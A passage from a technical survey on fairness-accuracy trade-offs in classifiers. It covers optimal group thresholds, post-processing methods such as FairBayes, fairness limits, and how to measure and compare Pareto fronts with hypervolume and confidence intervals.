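Training for a target ratio makes the dial setting match the balance of losses more closely, but the match is still far from perfect. In Navon's fairness experiments, the exact-search hypernetwork scored between 0.36 and 0.82 for uniformity, below separately trained exact Pareto search on all three datasets. The separate models had an advantage, since Navon and colleagues tested them on the same preference vectors they were trained for. The weighted-sum hypernetwork scored only 0.11 on Default, and the worst possible score for three losses is about −0.10. Its dial setting is therefore a poor guide to the balance the user will get. The low score isn't evidence of bad classifiers, though, because a weighted sum doesn't target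 a particular ratio.

After training, an engineer can instead run the model on validation data at a few hundred values of λ and record the accuracy and disparity for each. A bank that wants a disparity of at most 0.05 can then pick the most accurate setting that meets the limit. The engineer can also use these results to find settings that others dominate, including ranges where a larger λ increases disparity.

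The list cannot show whether the model as a whole performs worse than separately trained models would. To check that, the engineer needs to train a few ordinary models, as Taufiq and colleagues did, but it makes sense to place two of them at the ends of the range instead of choosing weights at random. With a third in the middle, the total is four training runs, including the one for the model that covers every weight, instead of 40. If an ordinary model is clearly better, the engineer can add it to the front and use it there.

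## Moving group thresholds, and the best front possible

Training with a penalty, a limit or a preference input builds the trade-off into a model's parameters. An engineer can instead train a model for accuracy alone, then adjust each group's threshold for turning scores into decisions. If the scores are exact probabilities, no other way of using the same information gives a better front for demographic parity or equal opportunity.

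### Deriving the thresholds

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the bank, 700 in group A and 300 in group B, and the bank approves a larger share of group A. It knows each applicant's true probability of repayment, η, and wants to maximize

accuracy − t × (selection rate of A − selection rate of B).

Here t is the preference weight λ, applied to a gap that keeps its sign.

The bank can consider one applicant at a time. Approval is right with probability η and denial with probability 1 − η, so approving someone adds 2η − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions. In group A it also raises the selection rate by 1/700. If p₁ = 0.7 is group A's share of the applicants, approval changes the objective by (2η − 1 − t/p₁)/1,000. This is positive when

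η > 1/2 + t/(2p₁).

In group B, whose share is p₀ = 0.3, each approval narrows the gap, so the sign of the last term changes:

η > 1/2 − t/(2p₀).

With t = 0.06, the thresholds are about 0.54 and 0.40:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.5 + 0.06/1.4 = 0.543 | 0.5 − 0.06/0.6 = 0.40 |
| Expected errors added by the last decision reversed | 0.086 | 0.20 |
| Reduction in the gap from that decision | 1/700 | 1/300 |
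| Accuracy lost per unit of gap removed | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Group B's threshold moves further because each decision has more effect on a small group's selection rate. The last row equals t for both groups. If the two figures differed, the bank could close the same gap with fewer errors by moving one threshold a little more and the other a little less.

*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derives the rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most powerful statistical tests. One of its summary formulas gives the shift as t/p, twice the correct size, but its general rule agrees with the derivation above, as does *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024).

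Equal opportunity leads to different thresholds. If r is the share of all applicants who belong to a group and would repay, the threshold is r/(2r − t) in the favored group and r/(2r + t) in the other. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, r is 0.35 in group A and 0.09 in group B, so t = 0.06 gives thresholds of 0.55 and 0.375.

The reductions algorithm makes the same shift during training. In the earlier example with equal groups, it added 0.2 to the cost of approving someone in group A and subtracted 0.2 in group B. A classifier that minimizes those costs approves people above 0.6 in group A and above 0.4 in group B, which are the thresholds for t = 0.1.

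Changing the preference weight after training therefore requires only new thresholds. Zeng and colleagues turn this into a method that later work calls FairBayes:

1. Train a model to estimate η as accurately as possible.
2. Measure the gap at a threshold of 0.5 for both groups. If it is within the chosen limit, keep that threshold.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest t that brings the gap within the limit. Raising t never widens the signed gap, so the engineer can search by repeatedly halving an interval.

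In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) timed this on the face photographs in CelebA. Training took about half an hour, and finding new thresholds took 0.05 seconds.

Zeng and colleagues also prove that raising t from zero until the gap closes traces the whole ideal front, and that this front is convex. Each further cut in disparity of the same size therefore lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. For these measures, the ideal front has no dents, so any dent in a trained front comes from a restricted model or imperfect training. The proofs assume that scores vary continuously. If many applicants share a score exactly at the threshold, the optimal rule may have to choose among them at random.

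### Which fairness measures lead to thresholds

Wilms and Heitz extend the result to many other goals. They assign a benefit or harm to each combination of decision and outcome and average it over each group. They prove that, for any single fairness score calculated from these averages, every rule on the front applies one threshold per group to the probability of a positive outcome. The proof covers gaps in selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. It also covers predictive parity, under which approved people are equally likely to repay in both groups, and scores that look only at the worst-off group or give its welfare extra weight. The decision maker's goal can be profit instead of accuracy.

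Their proof swaps decisions within a group. Suppose the bank approves someone with a 40 percent chance of repaying and denies someone in the same group with a 60 percent chance. Swapping the two decisions leaves the selection rate unchanged and raises the expected number of correct decisions from 0.8 to 1.2. If no such swap can improve a rule, the rule must be a threshold.

The theorem does not cover equalized odds, which involves two gaps at once. Zeng and colleagues derive an optimal rule for it, but the proof is much longer.

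Sometimes the optimal threshold is an upper limit, so that only people with probabilities below it get the positive decision. This can happen when a positive decision helps some people and harms others. In one of Wilms and Heitz's examples, treatment is worth +1 to a sick patient and −1 to a healthy one, who gets only the side effects. The provider gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one. The goal is to equalize the average benefit of the two groups.

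One way to do that is to reduce the benefit to the better-off group. Denying treatment to someone with a 90 percent chance of being sick lowers that group's total benefit by 0.8, and the provider loses 0.85. Denying it to someone with a 60 percent chance lowers the benefit by 0.2, and the provider loses 0.4, about twice as much per unit of benefit removed. The provider therefore loses least by turning away the people who need the treatment most. In the example, the optimal rule treats everyone in the better-off group once the gap has fallen to 0.18. To reduce the gap further, it starts turning away the patients most likely to be sick.

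A front computed using only ordinary thresholds would miss these rules and look worse than the true front. But few hospitals would want to use them, so a case like this is a reason to reconsider the fairness score. Such a case cannot arise under demographic parity, which counts every approval as an equal benefit.

### Comparison with a trained front

The theorem gives a benchmark for any trained front. Wilms and Heitz tested Liu and Vicente's gradient method on the Adult dataset against their own logistic regression. Neither model had gender as an input. Wilms and Heitz trained the regression on 5,000 people, tried each of 100 thresholds for men with each of 100 for women, and kept the undominated pairs. On 40,222 test examples, this front clearly dominated Liu and Vicente's.

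The comparison favors the thresholds in two ways. They use gender when making the decision, and Wilms and Heitz picked the best pairs on the test data, although this should matter little with 40,000 people. Using gender cannot explain the whole difference, because the threshold front was also ahead at its most accurate point, where the ideal threshold is 0.5 for both groups.

Wilms and Heitz then sorted people by the regression's score and calculated the share of each score band that the gradient-trained model approved. At a demographic parity gap of 0.05, the share rose at a lower score for one gender than for the other. The model had in effect learned separate thresholds for men and women without being given their gender, presumably by using other features that correlate with it. Its thresholds were blurred, with approval rates rising gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1. Some blur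 is unavoidable in this test, since any model that ranks people slightly differently from the regression will show it.

Wilms and Heitz call the observation anecdotal, but their theorem gives a reason to expect it elsewhere. Optimal rules use group thresholds, so a method that gets close to the front should approximate those thresholds as far as its inputs allow. Leaving out the sensitive attribute therefore does not guarantee that a model treats equally qualified people from both groups the same way.

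### Imperfect scores, unknown groups and several measures

Real scores are estimates of η. Suppose the bank's model overestimates everyone in group B by 0.05. A threshold of 0.40 then admits people whose true chance of repaying is as low as 0.35, and the last approvals in group B lower accuracy by 0.09 per unit of gap closed, instead of 0.06. The bank can still reach its target for demographic parity, because it can count approvals without knowing who will repay, but it loses more accuracy than necessary.

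Group thresholds also require the bank to know each applicant's group when it decides, and the law may forbid it to use that information. If it can estimate the probability q that an applicant belongs to group A from the other features, the same derivation gives a personal threshold:

1/2 + (t/2) × (q/p₁ − (1 − q)/p₀).

With t = 0.06 and the shares above, the threshold is 0.543 for someone who is certainly in group A and 0.40 for someone who is certainly in group B. An applicant whose features reveal nothing about group has q = 0.7 and gets the ordinary threshold of 0.5. The less the features reveal about group, the less the bank can reduce the gap for a given loss of accuracy.

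A single threshold per group may not be enough if the bank wants to satisfy several fairness measures at once. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) first calculate the true and false positive rates that each threshold would give in each group. Choosing randomly between thresholds can achieve any rates in between. Their method picks one pair of rates for each group to meet all the fairness limits with the fewest errors, then randomizes decisions to match those rates.

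They limited the gaps in selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and predictive parity to 0.05 each. They used COMPAS, with two groups, and ACSIncome, a newer census dataset, with five groups. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of a method that targets demographic parity alone. The last column comes from an oracle that chose its decision rule using the test labels.

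| Dataset | No limits | Demographic parity only | Four limits | Four limits, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ACSIncome | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Enforcing demographic parity alone lowered accuracy by about one point, while the full combination lowered it by seven to ten. The oracle lost nearly as much, so better tuning of the decision rule could have recovered little of this loss. Even with the full combination, the gap in predictive parity averaged 0.07 on test data, slightly above the limit. Jiang and Dobriban also warn that noise in small samples can distort the estimated probabilities and thresholds, making it seem that no rule satisfies all the limits.

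### More than two classes

A threshold separates two answers, so it does not directly apply to a classifier that chooses among several. Zhang and colleagues prove that the optimal fair rule then adjusts the score of each class and picks the class with the highest adjusted score. For demographic parity, the adjusted score of class i is

probability of class i + the sum over groups of λᵢ,ₐ × (1 − qₐ/pₐ),

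where qₐ is the estimated probability that the person belongs to group a, pₐ is the group's population share, and λᵢ,ₐ is a multiplier for that combination of class and group.

Suppose a classifier assigns occupations to biographies, 70 percent of which describe men, and labels men "surgeon" too often. The multiplier for men and "surgeon" is 0.2 and all others are zero. One biography has a score of 0.45 for surgeon, 0.40 for physician and 0.15 for nurse:

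| Probability that the person is a man | Adjusted score for surgeon | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 − 0.086 = 0.364 | Physician |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | Surgeon |
| 0 | 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65 | Surgeon |

With only two classes, the same multiplier would reproduce the bank's thresholds of 0.543 and 0.40. The rule requires only an estimate of group membership, so the classifier can apply it without taking anyone's gender as an input.

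Zhang and colleagues offer two ways to find the multipliers. The first finds them during training and works much like the reductions algorithm, with a weighted cross-entropy loss. The second keeps a trained model fixed, trains another model to estimate group membership, and fits the multipliers to both models' scores. Fitting the multipliers is a convex problem, and a small added term makes it smooth, so gradient descent converges quickly. Errors in either model's estimates carry over into the result, so the method is guaranteed to reach the front only as those errors approach zero.

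They tested the methods on Adult and on three tasks with at least four classes each, from ACSIncome, CelebA and the Brazilian exam dataset ENEM. Overall, both versions gave better trade-offs than competing methods of the same type. Combining the two usually gave results in between. This fits the theory, since both aim for the same optimal rule, so the second step has little left to correct.

### Training features for later threshold shifts

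A fairness correction made after training can fail completely if the first model has thrown away useful information. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, show this with one ordinary feature and the sensitive attribute, each either 0 or 1. Both predict the label, but the attribute does so slightly better. Suppose the attribute matches the label for 95 percent of people and the feature for 90 percent, their errors are independent, and both labels are equally common. The probabilities of a positive label are then:

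| Attribute | Feature | Probability of a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The most accurate yes-or-no classifier follows the attribute and ignores the feature, because the attribute always determines which side of 0.5 a person's probability falls on. Everyone in a group gets the same decision, so a later correction based only on decisions and groups cannot treat members of the same group differently except at random. To satisfy equalized odds, the correction has to give everyone in both groups the same random chance of approval, which reduces accuracy to 50 percent. A classifier that followed the feature would satisfy equalized odds with 90 percent accuracy.

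The engineer could have avoided this by keeping the probabilities, since a threshold of 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second would reproduce the feature exactly. But Woodworth and colleagues show that a probability model can also fail this way if it is too simple. A model allowed to use only one feature would choose the sensitive attribute, and no threshold could then recover the other feature. They conclude that, in general, training has to take fairness into account.

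Sakata and Fukuchi combine the two approaches in a method called Guidance to Fairest-Boundary. It trains a model whose scores suit later threshold shifts, then uses FairBayes to set the thresholds. The method handles demographic parity, equal opportunity and gaps in false positive rates, but not equalized odds.

The method is based on a formula for the accuracy that a bank regains when it relaxes its fairness limit. Suppose demographic parity requires a threshold of 0.35 in group B. As the limit loosens, the threshold moves back towards 0.50 and the bank reverses some approvals. Reversing an approval adds 0.28 expected correct decisions if the person has η = 0.36, but only 0.02 if η = 0.49. The bank reverses the approvals closest to 0.35 first, so a small relaxation regains a lot of accuracy if many people are near that threshold.

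The formula leaves out a loss of accuracy at the fair end of the front. For ten people with scores of 0.36, the expected number of correct decisions is 3.6 under the fairest threshold and 6.4 under the ordinary one. For ten people with scores of 0.49, the numbers are 4.9 and 5.1. Moving scores towards 0.35 therefore increases the accuracy gained from relaxation, partly by making the fairest classifier less accurate. Experiments are needed to determine whether the front improves as a whole.

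Sakata and Fukuchi split the network into feature layers and final layers, and train them together:

1. The final layers minimize prediction loss alone, so that the scores remain good estimates of probability.
2. For each batch, the method finds the thresholds that would close the gap between groups.
3. The feature layers minimize a mixture of prediction loss and the distance from each score to its group's fairest threshold. The distance counts only for scores between that threshold and 0.5.

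This is bilevel training because updates to the feature layers must account for how the final layers will change in response. Replacing the yes-or-no decisions with sigmoids makes it possible to calculate how the fairest thresholds move as the model's scores change.

The experiments used demographic parity on four datasets. The models predicted whether people in CelebA photographs were labeled attractive, whether people in UTKFace photographs were at least 30, whether people in Adult had a high income, and whether COMPAS defendants reoffended. The sensitive attribute was gender, except in COMPAS, where it was race. FairBiNN, another bilevel method, trains some layers of a network for accuracy and others for fairness, and needs a new run for each trade-off.

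Each method had ten trade-off settings and five runs. The first figure in each cell is hypervolume, where higher is better. The second is an inverted hypervolume, measured from the best corner of the plot. It grows when some settings give poor classifiers, so lower is better.

| Method | CelebA | UTKFace | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Pareto search | 0.773 / 0.456 | 0.846 / 0.444 | 0.724 / 0.480 | 0.819 / 0.221 |
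| FairBiNN | 0.692 / 0.383 | 0.888 / 0.258 | 0.755 / 0.351 | 0.841 / 0.216 |
| Weight-conditioned model | 0.607 / 0.322 | 0.748 / 0.156 | 0.649 / 0.431 | 0.644 / 0.366 |
| FairBayes | 0.726 / 0.262 | 0.820 / 0.156 | 0.785 / 0.253 | 0.760 / 0.172 |
| Guidance to Fairest-Boundary | 0.820 / 0.227 | 0.858 / 0.101 | 0.801 / 0.251 | 0.816 / 0.140 |

The new method had the highest hypervolume on CelebA and Adult, while FairBiNN had the highest on UTKFace and COMPAS. Exact Pareto search also scored marginally higher than the new method on COMPAS. The new method had the lowest inverted hypervolume on every dataset, so it produced the fewest poor settings.

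The most informative comparison is with FairBayes, which uses the same threshold search without the special training. On CelebA, the gain over FairBayes was 0.094, which is large compared with the standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.026. On Adult it was 0.016, with standard deviations of about 0.04, so the special training may have made no real difference there.

Comparisons with the other methods are less even. Sakata and Fukuchi selected both threshold methods by their hypervolume on validation data, but selected exact Pareto search and the weight-conditioned model by their losses. They also drew the weight-conditioned model's λ evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.000001 to 10, so about 57 percent of its training batches had a λ below 0.01. That may have left too few batches for learning the fair end of the front.

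Training the new method on CelebA took about 50 minutes, compared with 30 for FairBayes. Exact Pareto search took 76 minutes for each setting, or almost 13 hours for ten. An engineer who already has a good model and is allowed to use group membership could reasonably try plain thresholds first and retrain the features only if the resulting front isn't good enough. The new method works only with two groups and two possible labels so far.

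### Data-space and label-space limits

Changing the thresholds cannot add information that the inputs lack. In *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024) distinguish two limits. The data-space limit is the best front for classifiers that see only the given inputs, such as a photograph. The label-space limit is the best front for an oracle that knows everyone's true label and group. No classifier can beat the label-space limit, which depends only on how labels are distributed across groups.

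The earlier example of a perfect predictor gives the label-space limit for the bank with two equal groups. Under demographic parity, the limit runs from an accuracy of 1 with a gap of 0.2 to an accuracy of 0.90 with no gap. Under equal opportunity or equalized odds, it is flat at an accuracy of 1.

The two limits divide the plot into three regions. Classifiers can reach the first with the given data and the second only with additional data, and no classifier can reach the third.

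Dehdashtian and colleagues estimate both limits with a neural network called U-FaTE. One part extracts features from the inputs, and a second part, the encoder, turns them into a representation that should reveal the label but not the group. The training objective is

(1 − λ) × dependence on the label − λ × dependence on the group.

A kernel measure captures both kinds of dependence, including nonlinear ones. For fixed features, the best encoder can be computed exactly, so training alternates between computing it and adjusting the feature extractor by gradient descent. An ordinary classifier then predicts the label from the finished representation. Repeating this for several values of λ between 0 and 1 gives the data-space curve. For the label-space curve, the network also receives the true label and group as inputs.

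The resulting curves are estimates and could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Dehdashtian and colleagues fit them to all the available examples without setting aside a test set, which can make the limits look better than they are. But they say that U-FaTE is not guaranteed to find the optimum and that its curves are probably suboptimal.

They used the curves to assess more than 1,000 pre-trained image models. Over 100 were CLIP models, which match images with text and can classify photographs without further training. They added a logistic classifier to each of the others, more than 900 models trained on labeled images. One task was to detect high cheekbones in CelebA, with four groups defined by sex and age. The other was to predict sex in FairFace, a set of face photographs, across seven racial groups.

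Most models were far from the estimated limits. On CelebA, all the CLIP models fell well short of the data-space curve, partly because they were bad at recognizing high cheekbones. The best of the other models reached the curve only where disparity was high, with gaps of more than 11 points in equal opportunity and equalized odds and more than 20 in demographic parity. On FairFace, the CLIP models were much more accurate, but the more accurate ones tended to have larger disparities. Among the 900 models with an added classifier, those that were more accurate on FairFace tended to have smaller disparities in equal opportunity and equalized odds.

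These distances are for models that had not been trained to reduce disparity on these tasks. Dehdashtian and colleagues also did not adjust the models' thresholds by group, so some could probably get much closer to the curve with little effort. Methods designed for fairness also fell short of the curve on FairFace, but by less. Adversarial training reached 93.4 percent accuracy with an equal opportunity gap of 1.3 points, while the estimated limit was 96.2 percent with a gap of 0.3.

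A few of the 900 models did better than the data-space curve on FairFace. Dehdashtian and colleagues attribute this to the additional images those models saw in pre-training. But a pre-trained model still predicts from the photograph alone, and the ideal data-space limit covers every rule that does so. A model beyond the curve therefore suggests that the curve underestimates the limit, either because training stopped short of the optimum or because the network behind the curve was too small. It may still be possible to improve a model that lies on the curve.

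## Measuring and comparing fronts

Classifiers on a front are measured on limited data, so their test accuracy and disparity differ somewhat from their values on the whole population. This affects fronts more than single classifiers, because drawing a front means keeping the classifiers that look best. Taufiq and colleagues demonstrate the problem by measuring one trained model on two samples of COMPAS. At accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66, one resulting curve has more disparity than the other. Someone who mistook them for the curves of two methods would wrongly conclude that one method was worse.

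### Luck and selection

Suppose the bank trains 100 classifiers that all have a true accuracy of 0.80, and tests each on a different random sample of 1,000 applicants. The standard error of each measured accuracy is about 0.013, so the best of the 100 will typically score about 0.83. If the bank then removes the dominated classifiers, those that remain are mostly the lucky ones, and the accurate end of the front is about three percentage points too high.

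Testing every classifier on the same 1,000 people reduces the problem, because the classifiers make many of the same mistakes. Pooling many train-test splits, as Wei and Niethammer recommend, makes the problem worse on small datasets. Each split has its own test set, so a model from an easy split can dominate an equally good one from a hard split.

The usual remedy is to pick the undominated classifiers on validation data and then measure only those on the test data. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs*, call this a priori analysis. In a posteriori analysis, the engineer picks them on the test data itself. That describes the best trade-offs the models reached on those particular people, but nobody could have known in advance which models to pick. The paper's open-source software, fairical, supports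 both. With a priori analysis, some of the chosen classifiers will be dominated on the test data. They should stay in the plot, since removing them would bring back the selection effect.

Random seeds cause the same problem. The best of ten runs is typically about 1.5 standard deviations better than the average run. In the COMPAS experiment with a penalty on mean scores, accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across splits, so the best of ten would look almost six points better than a typical run. A method that gets ten runs per weight will therefore look better than an identical method that gets one.

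Measured disparity is especially noisy when groups are small. Suppose a classifier would approve 37.5 percent of each group in the long run, so its true demographic parity gap is zero. With 100 test applicants per group, the measured gap would still average about 0.055, because a chance difference in either direction counts as disparity. The equal opportunity gap is even noisier because it is measured only on applicants who would repay. If there are 50 such applicants in group A and 30 in group B, and the classifier would approve 70 percent of them in each group in the long run, the measured gap would average about 0.084.

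Noise raises the measured disparity of a fair classifier, but selection favors classifiers whose measured disparity is lower than their true disparity. Suppose 20 classifiers all have a true demographic parity gap of 0.10, and the bank tests each on a different sample of 100 people per group. The chance that at least one has a measured gap below 0.02 is about 80 percent, and that classifier will probably end up at the fair end of the front.

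### Hypervolume and the reference point

After measuring the points, researchers often reduce the front to one number. The most common is hypervolume, the area that the front dominates. To compute it, they choose a reference point that is worse than the classifiers they care about and draw a rectangle from each classifier to that point. Hypervolume is the total area inside the rectangles, with overlap counted once.

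Take the bank's classifiers A, B and C from the earlier example of a dent. Their errors and disparities are (0.10, 0.20), (0.14, 0.12) and (0.16, 0.02). The area is easiest to add up in vertical slices, from the lowest error to the reference point:

| Range of error | Lowest disparity available | Area with reference (0.5, 0.3) | Area with reference (0.2, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.20 (A) | 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
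| 0.14 to 0.16 | 0.12 (B) | 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| 0.16 to the reference | 0.02 (C) | 0.34 × 0.28 = 0.0952 | 0.04 × 0.28 = 0.0112 |
| Total | | 0.1028 | 0.0188 |

B adds 0.0016 to the hypervolume with either reference point, as in the earlier example. This is 1.6 percent of the total with the distant point and 8.5 percent with the near one. Losing B would barely change the hypervolume measured from the distant point, even if a bank wanted a classifier from the middle of the front, such as B.

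The choice of reference point can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose one method produces A and B, and another produces only C. With the reference point at (0.5, 0.3), the first method has a hypervolume of 0.0688 and the second has 0.0952. With it at (0.2, 0.3), the first has 0.0148 and the second has 0.0112. Moving the reference point towards higher error adds the most area to the rectangle of the fairest classifier, so a reference point at high error favors methods that reach low disparity.

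It also rewards trivial classifiers. In the bank's original data, a classifier that denies everyone has an error of 0.40 and no disparity. Adding it to A, B and C would raise the hypervolume by 0.002 with the distant reference point, which is more than B contributes, but would add nothing with the near one.

If every classifier on one front has an equal or better counterpart on another, the second front's hypervolume is at least as high, whatever the reference point. But a front can have the higher hypervolume without dominating the other, as the comparison of A and B with C shows. Hypervolumes from different papers are also hard to compare. PraFFL had a hypervolume of 1.01 on Adult and Guidance to Fairest-Boundary had 0.801. An area above 1 is impossible if both measures run from 0 to 1 and the reference point is the worst corner, so the two papers must have used different scales or reference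 points.

Area under the curve is a close relative. Özbulak and colleagues describe a version that Little proposed in 2023, which plots the highest accuracy available at each level of fairness and takes the area underneath. For A, B and C, with disparity limits from 0 to 0.3 and steps between the points, the area is

0.10 × 0.84 + 0.08 × 0.86 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.2428.

This is the hypervolume with a reference point of (1, 0.3). An area under the curve therefore also has a reference point, even if unstated, and that point is rather distant.

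### Spread, uniformity and number of points

Özbulak and colleagues argue that one number leaves out too much, so fairical reports several:

- Hypervolume, with every measure on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Average spread, the share of the full range that the front covers on each measure, averaged over the measures. If the ideal front ran over 0.30 in error and 0.20 in disparity, A, B and C would cover 20 and 90 percent, for an average of 0.55. An older version multiplies the shares, which gives 0.18, and Özbulak and colleagues found that it collapses when a front is narrow on just one measure.
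- Uniformity, which depends on how evenly the points lie. The software counts each point's neighbors within a chosen radius and computes 1/(1 + standard deviation of the counts).
- The number of undominated points, relative to the system with the most.
- The share of all the system's points that are undominated.

None of the last four metrics shows how good the classifiers are. Removing B from A, B and C does not change the spread. Uniformity depends heavily on the radius. For A, B and C, it is 1 at a radius of 0.05, where no point has a neighbor. It falls to 0.63 at 0.10 and returns to 1 at 0.20, where every point has two neighbors.

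The number of points depends on how many weights the engineer tried. Fairical removes near-duplicates before counting, but only those within 0.000001 of each other, so two classifiers whose accuracies differ by a thousandth of a percentage point still count separately. A weight-conditioned model can produce hundreds of such points with almost no extra computation.

Fairical then plots the five scores on a radar chart, with one axis per score, and reports the area inside as an overall score. In one simulation by Özbulak and colleagues, a system with a single classifier had a hypervolume of 0.24, while an adjustable system with several undominated classifiers had 0.09. But the adjustable system had the larger radar area, 0.43 against 0.12, because it had more points and more spread. The researchers prefer the adjustable system overall, though they also call hypervolume the more reliable measure.

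Another weakness of the radar area is that it depends on the order of the axes, because it is proportional to the sum of the products of neighboring scores. The adjustable system's five scores were 0.09, 1.00, 0.89, 1.00 and 0.26, which give an area of 0.43 in that order. Reordering them as 1.00, 0.09, 1.00, 0.26 and 0.89 lowers the area to 0.31. A single classifier also gets a perfect score for uniformity, which is why another simulated system had a radar area of 0.21 despite a hypervolume of only 0.04.

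Radar area and hypervolume agreed better on real medical images. Özbulak and colleagues compared DenseNet, a convolutional network, with a lightly fine-tuned vision transformer. On retinal photographs from 1,291 people, with obesity as the sensitive attribute, the transformer led by 0.70 to 0.64 in hypervolume and 0.44 to 0.40 in radar area. On 662 chest X-rays, with gender as the attribute, DenseNet led by 0.86 to 0.79 in hypervolume and 0.29 to 0.26 in radar area. They chose the operating points on validation data in both cases, but for the X-rays they also measured the points on that data, so luck could explain some of DenseNet's lead.

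The software is most useful when there are more than two measures. For glaucoma, Özbulak and colleagues measured accuracy and two equalized odds gaps, one for gender and one for race. The fronts were therefore surfaces in three dimensions, and the researchers could not reliably tell from the plot which of two hypernetworks was better. Hypervolume still works in three dimensions, with boxes in place of rectangles.

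### Comparing disparity at the same accuracy

A bank uses only one classifier from the front, usually after deciding roughly how much accuracy it needs. A matched-utility comparison fits that situation better than an overall score because it compares the disparity of two methods at the same accuracy, across a range of accuracies. Suppose method 1 produces A, B and C, while method 2 produces one classifier with an error of 0.10 and a disparity of 0.16, and another with an error of 0.16 and a disparity of 0.10.

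| Required accuracy | Lowest disparity, method 1 | Lowest disparity, method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Method 1 has the higher hypervolume with both reference points used above: 0.1028 against 0.0764 with the first, and 0.0188 against 0.0164 with the second. A bank that needs 90 percent accuracy should still choose method 2. Comparing methods at the same accuracy also prevents one from looking fairer only because its classifiers are less accurate.

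A matched comparison does not need a reference point, but it is still subject to sampling error. Whether a difference of 0.04 in disparity can be distinguished from that error depends on the size of the test set and of its smallest group.

### Confidence intervals for the ideal front

Taufiq and colleagues put confidence intervals around the ideal curve, which gives the least disparity that any model of a given type can reach at a required accuracy. If a method's result lies above the interval, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and a better model probably exists. If it lies inside, the data are not enough to show that the method is worse than the best available.

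They start from their weight-conditioned model and measure it on calibration data, which they keep separate from the training data. The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to be from its true value without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. For n cases, the margin on accuracy is

δ = √(log(2/α) / 2n),

where α is the accepted chance of error. At α = 0.05, the logarithm is 3.69. Disparity needs a wider margin, because it is a difference between two averages and each comes from only part of the data. Taufiq and colleagues use a more elaborate method for disparity, based on subsampling. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the demographic parity gap gives a rough idea of the size:

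| Calibration cases | Margin on accuracy | Margin on the gap, equal groups | Margin on the gap, one group at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.027 | 0.045 |

With 1,000 cases and a small minority group, a measured gap of 0.10 leaves the true gap very uncertain. However, Hoeffding's inequality gives cautious margins. For an accuracy of 0.85 measured on 1,000 cases, the normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.022, which is half as wide. Taufiq and colleagues also tried the normal approximation, the bootstrap and Bernstein's inequality, which is tighter when the data vary little. Only the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are guaranteed to be valid at any sample size.

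A trained model gives an upper limit on the least disparity achievable at a given accuracy. Suppose that at one setting of λ the model has a measured accuracy of 0.85 and a gap of 0.10 on 10,000 calibration cases, with groups of equal size. With 95 percent confidence, its true accuracy is at least 0.836 and its true gap is at most 0.127. The least disparity achievable at an accuracy of 0.836 is therefore also at most 0.127, since this model does at least that well. A badly trained model gives a higher limit, which is less informative but still valid.

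**The lower limit.** The same measurements suggest that the model's true accuracy is at most 0.864 and its true gap is at least 0.073. These limits apply only to this model, and one that nobody has trained might have the same accuracy and a much smaller gap. The lower limit on the ideal curve is therefore 0.073 − Δ, where Δ is the difference between the model's gap and the smallest gap possible at its accuracy. Nobody knows Δ, because calculating it would require the ideal curve.

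Taufiq and colleagues estimate Δ from the two ordinary networks they trained for each front. If neither network beats the weight-conditioned model's curve on the calibration data, they set Δ to zero. Otherwise, they set Δ to the largest amount by which either network beats the curve, and lower the whole limit by Δ. In the example, an ordinary network with a gap 0.02 smaller than the curve's at the same accuracy would lower the limit from 0.073 to 0.053.

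This is a plausibility check, not a guarantee. Taufiq and colleagues prove that Δ shrinks towards zero as the training data grow, but only for a model with the least disparity on the training data among all models with the required training accuracy. Training a neural network on a surrogate loss may not find such a model. The upper limit can therefore support a claim that a method is suboptimal, but the lower limit is much weaker evidence that nothing better exists.

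The 95 percent confidence level applies to each setting separately. If the bank computes intervals at 40 settings, the chance that at least one misses the true value can be higher than 5 percent.

### How often each method fell short

Taufiq and colleagues used the intervals to compare methods on the same 12 combinations of dataset and fairness measure as before, reserving 10 percent of the data for calibration. The table shows the percentage of each method's results above, inside and below the Bernstein intervals. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

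| Method | Suboptimal | Inside the interval | Below the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% | 51% | 3% |
| Adjusting a trained model's output | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| Penalty with a log-sigmoid surrogate | 33% | 66% | 0% |
| Reductions algorithm | 21% | 79% | 0% |
| Penalty with a linear surrogate | 14% | 85% | 1% |
| Penalty using kernel density estimates | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| Separately trained networks | 2% | 98% | 0% |
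| Their weight-conditioned model | 0% | 100% | 0% |

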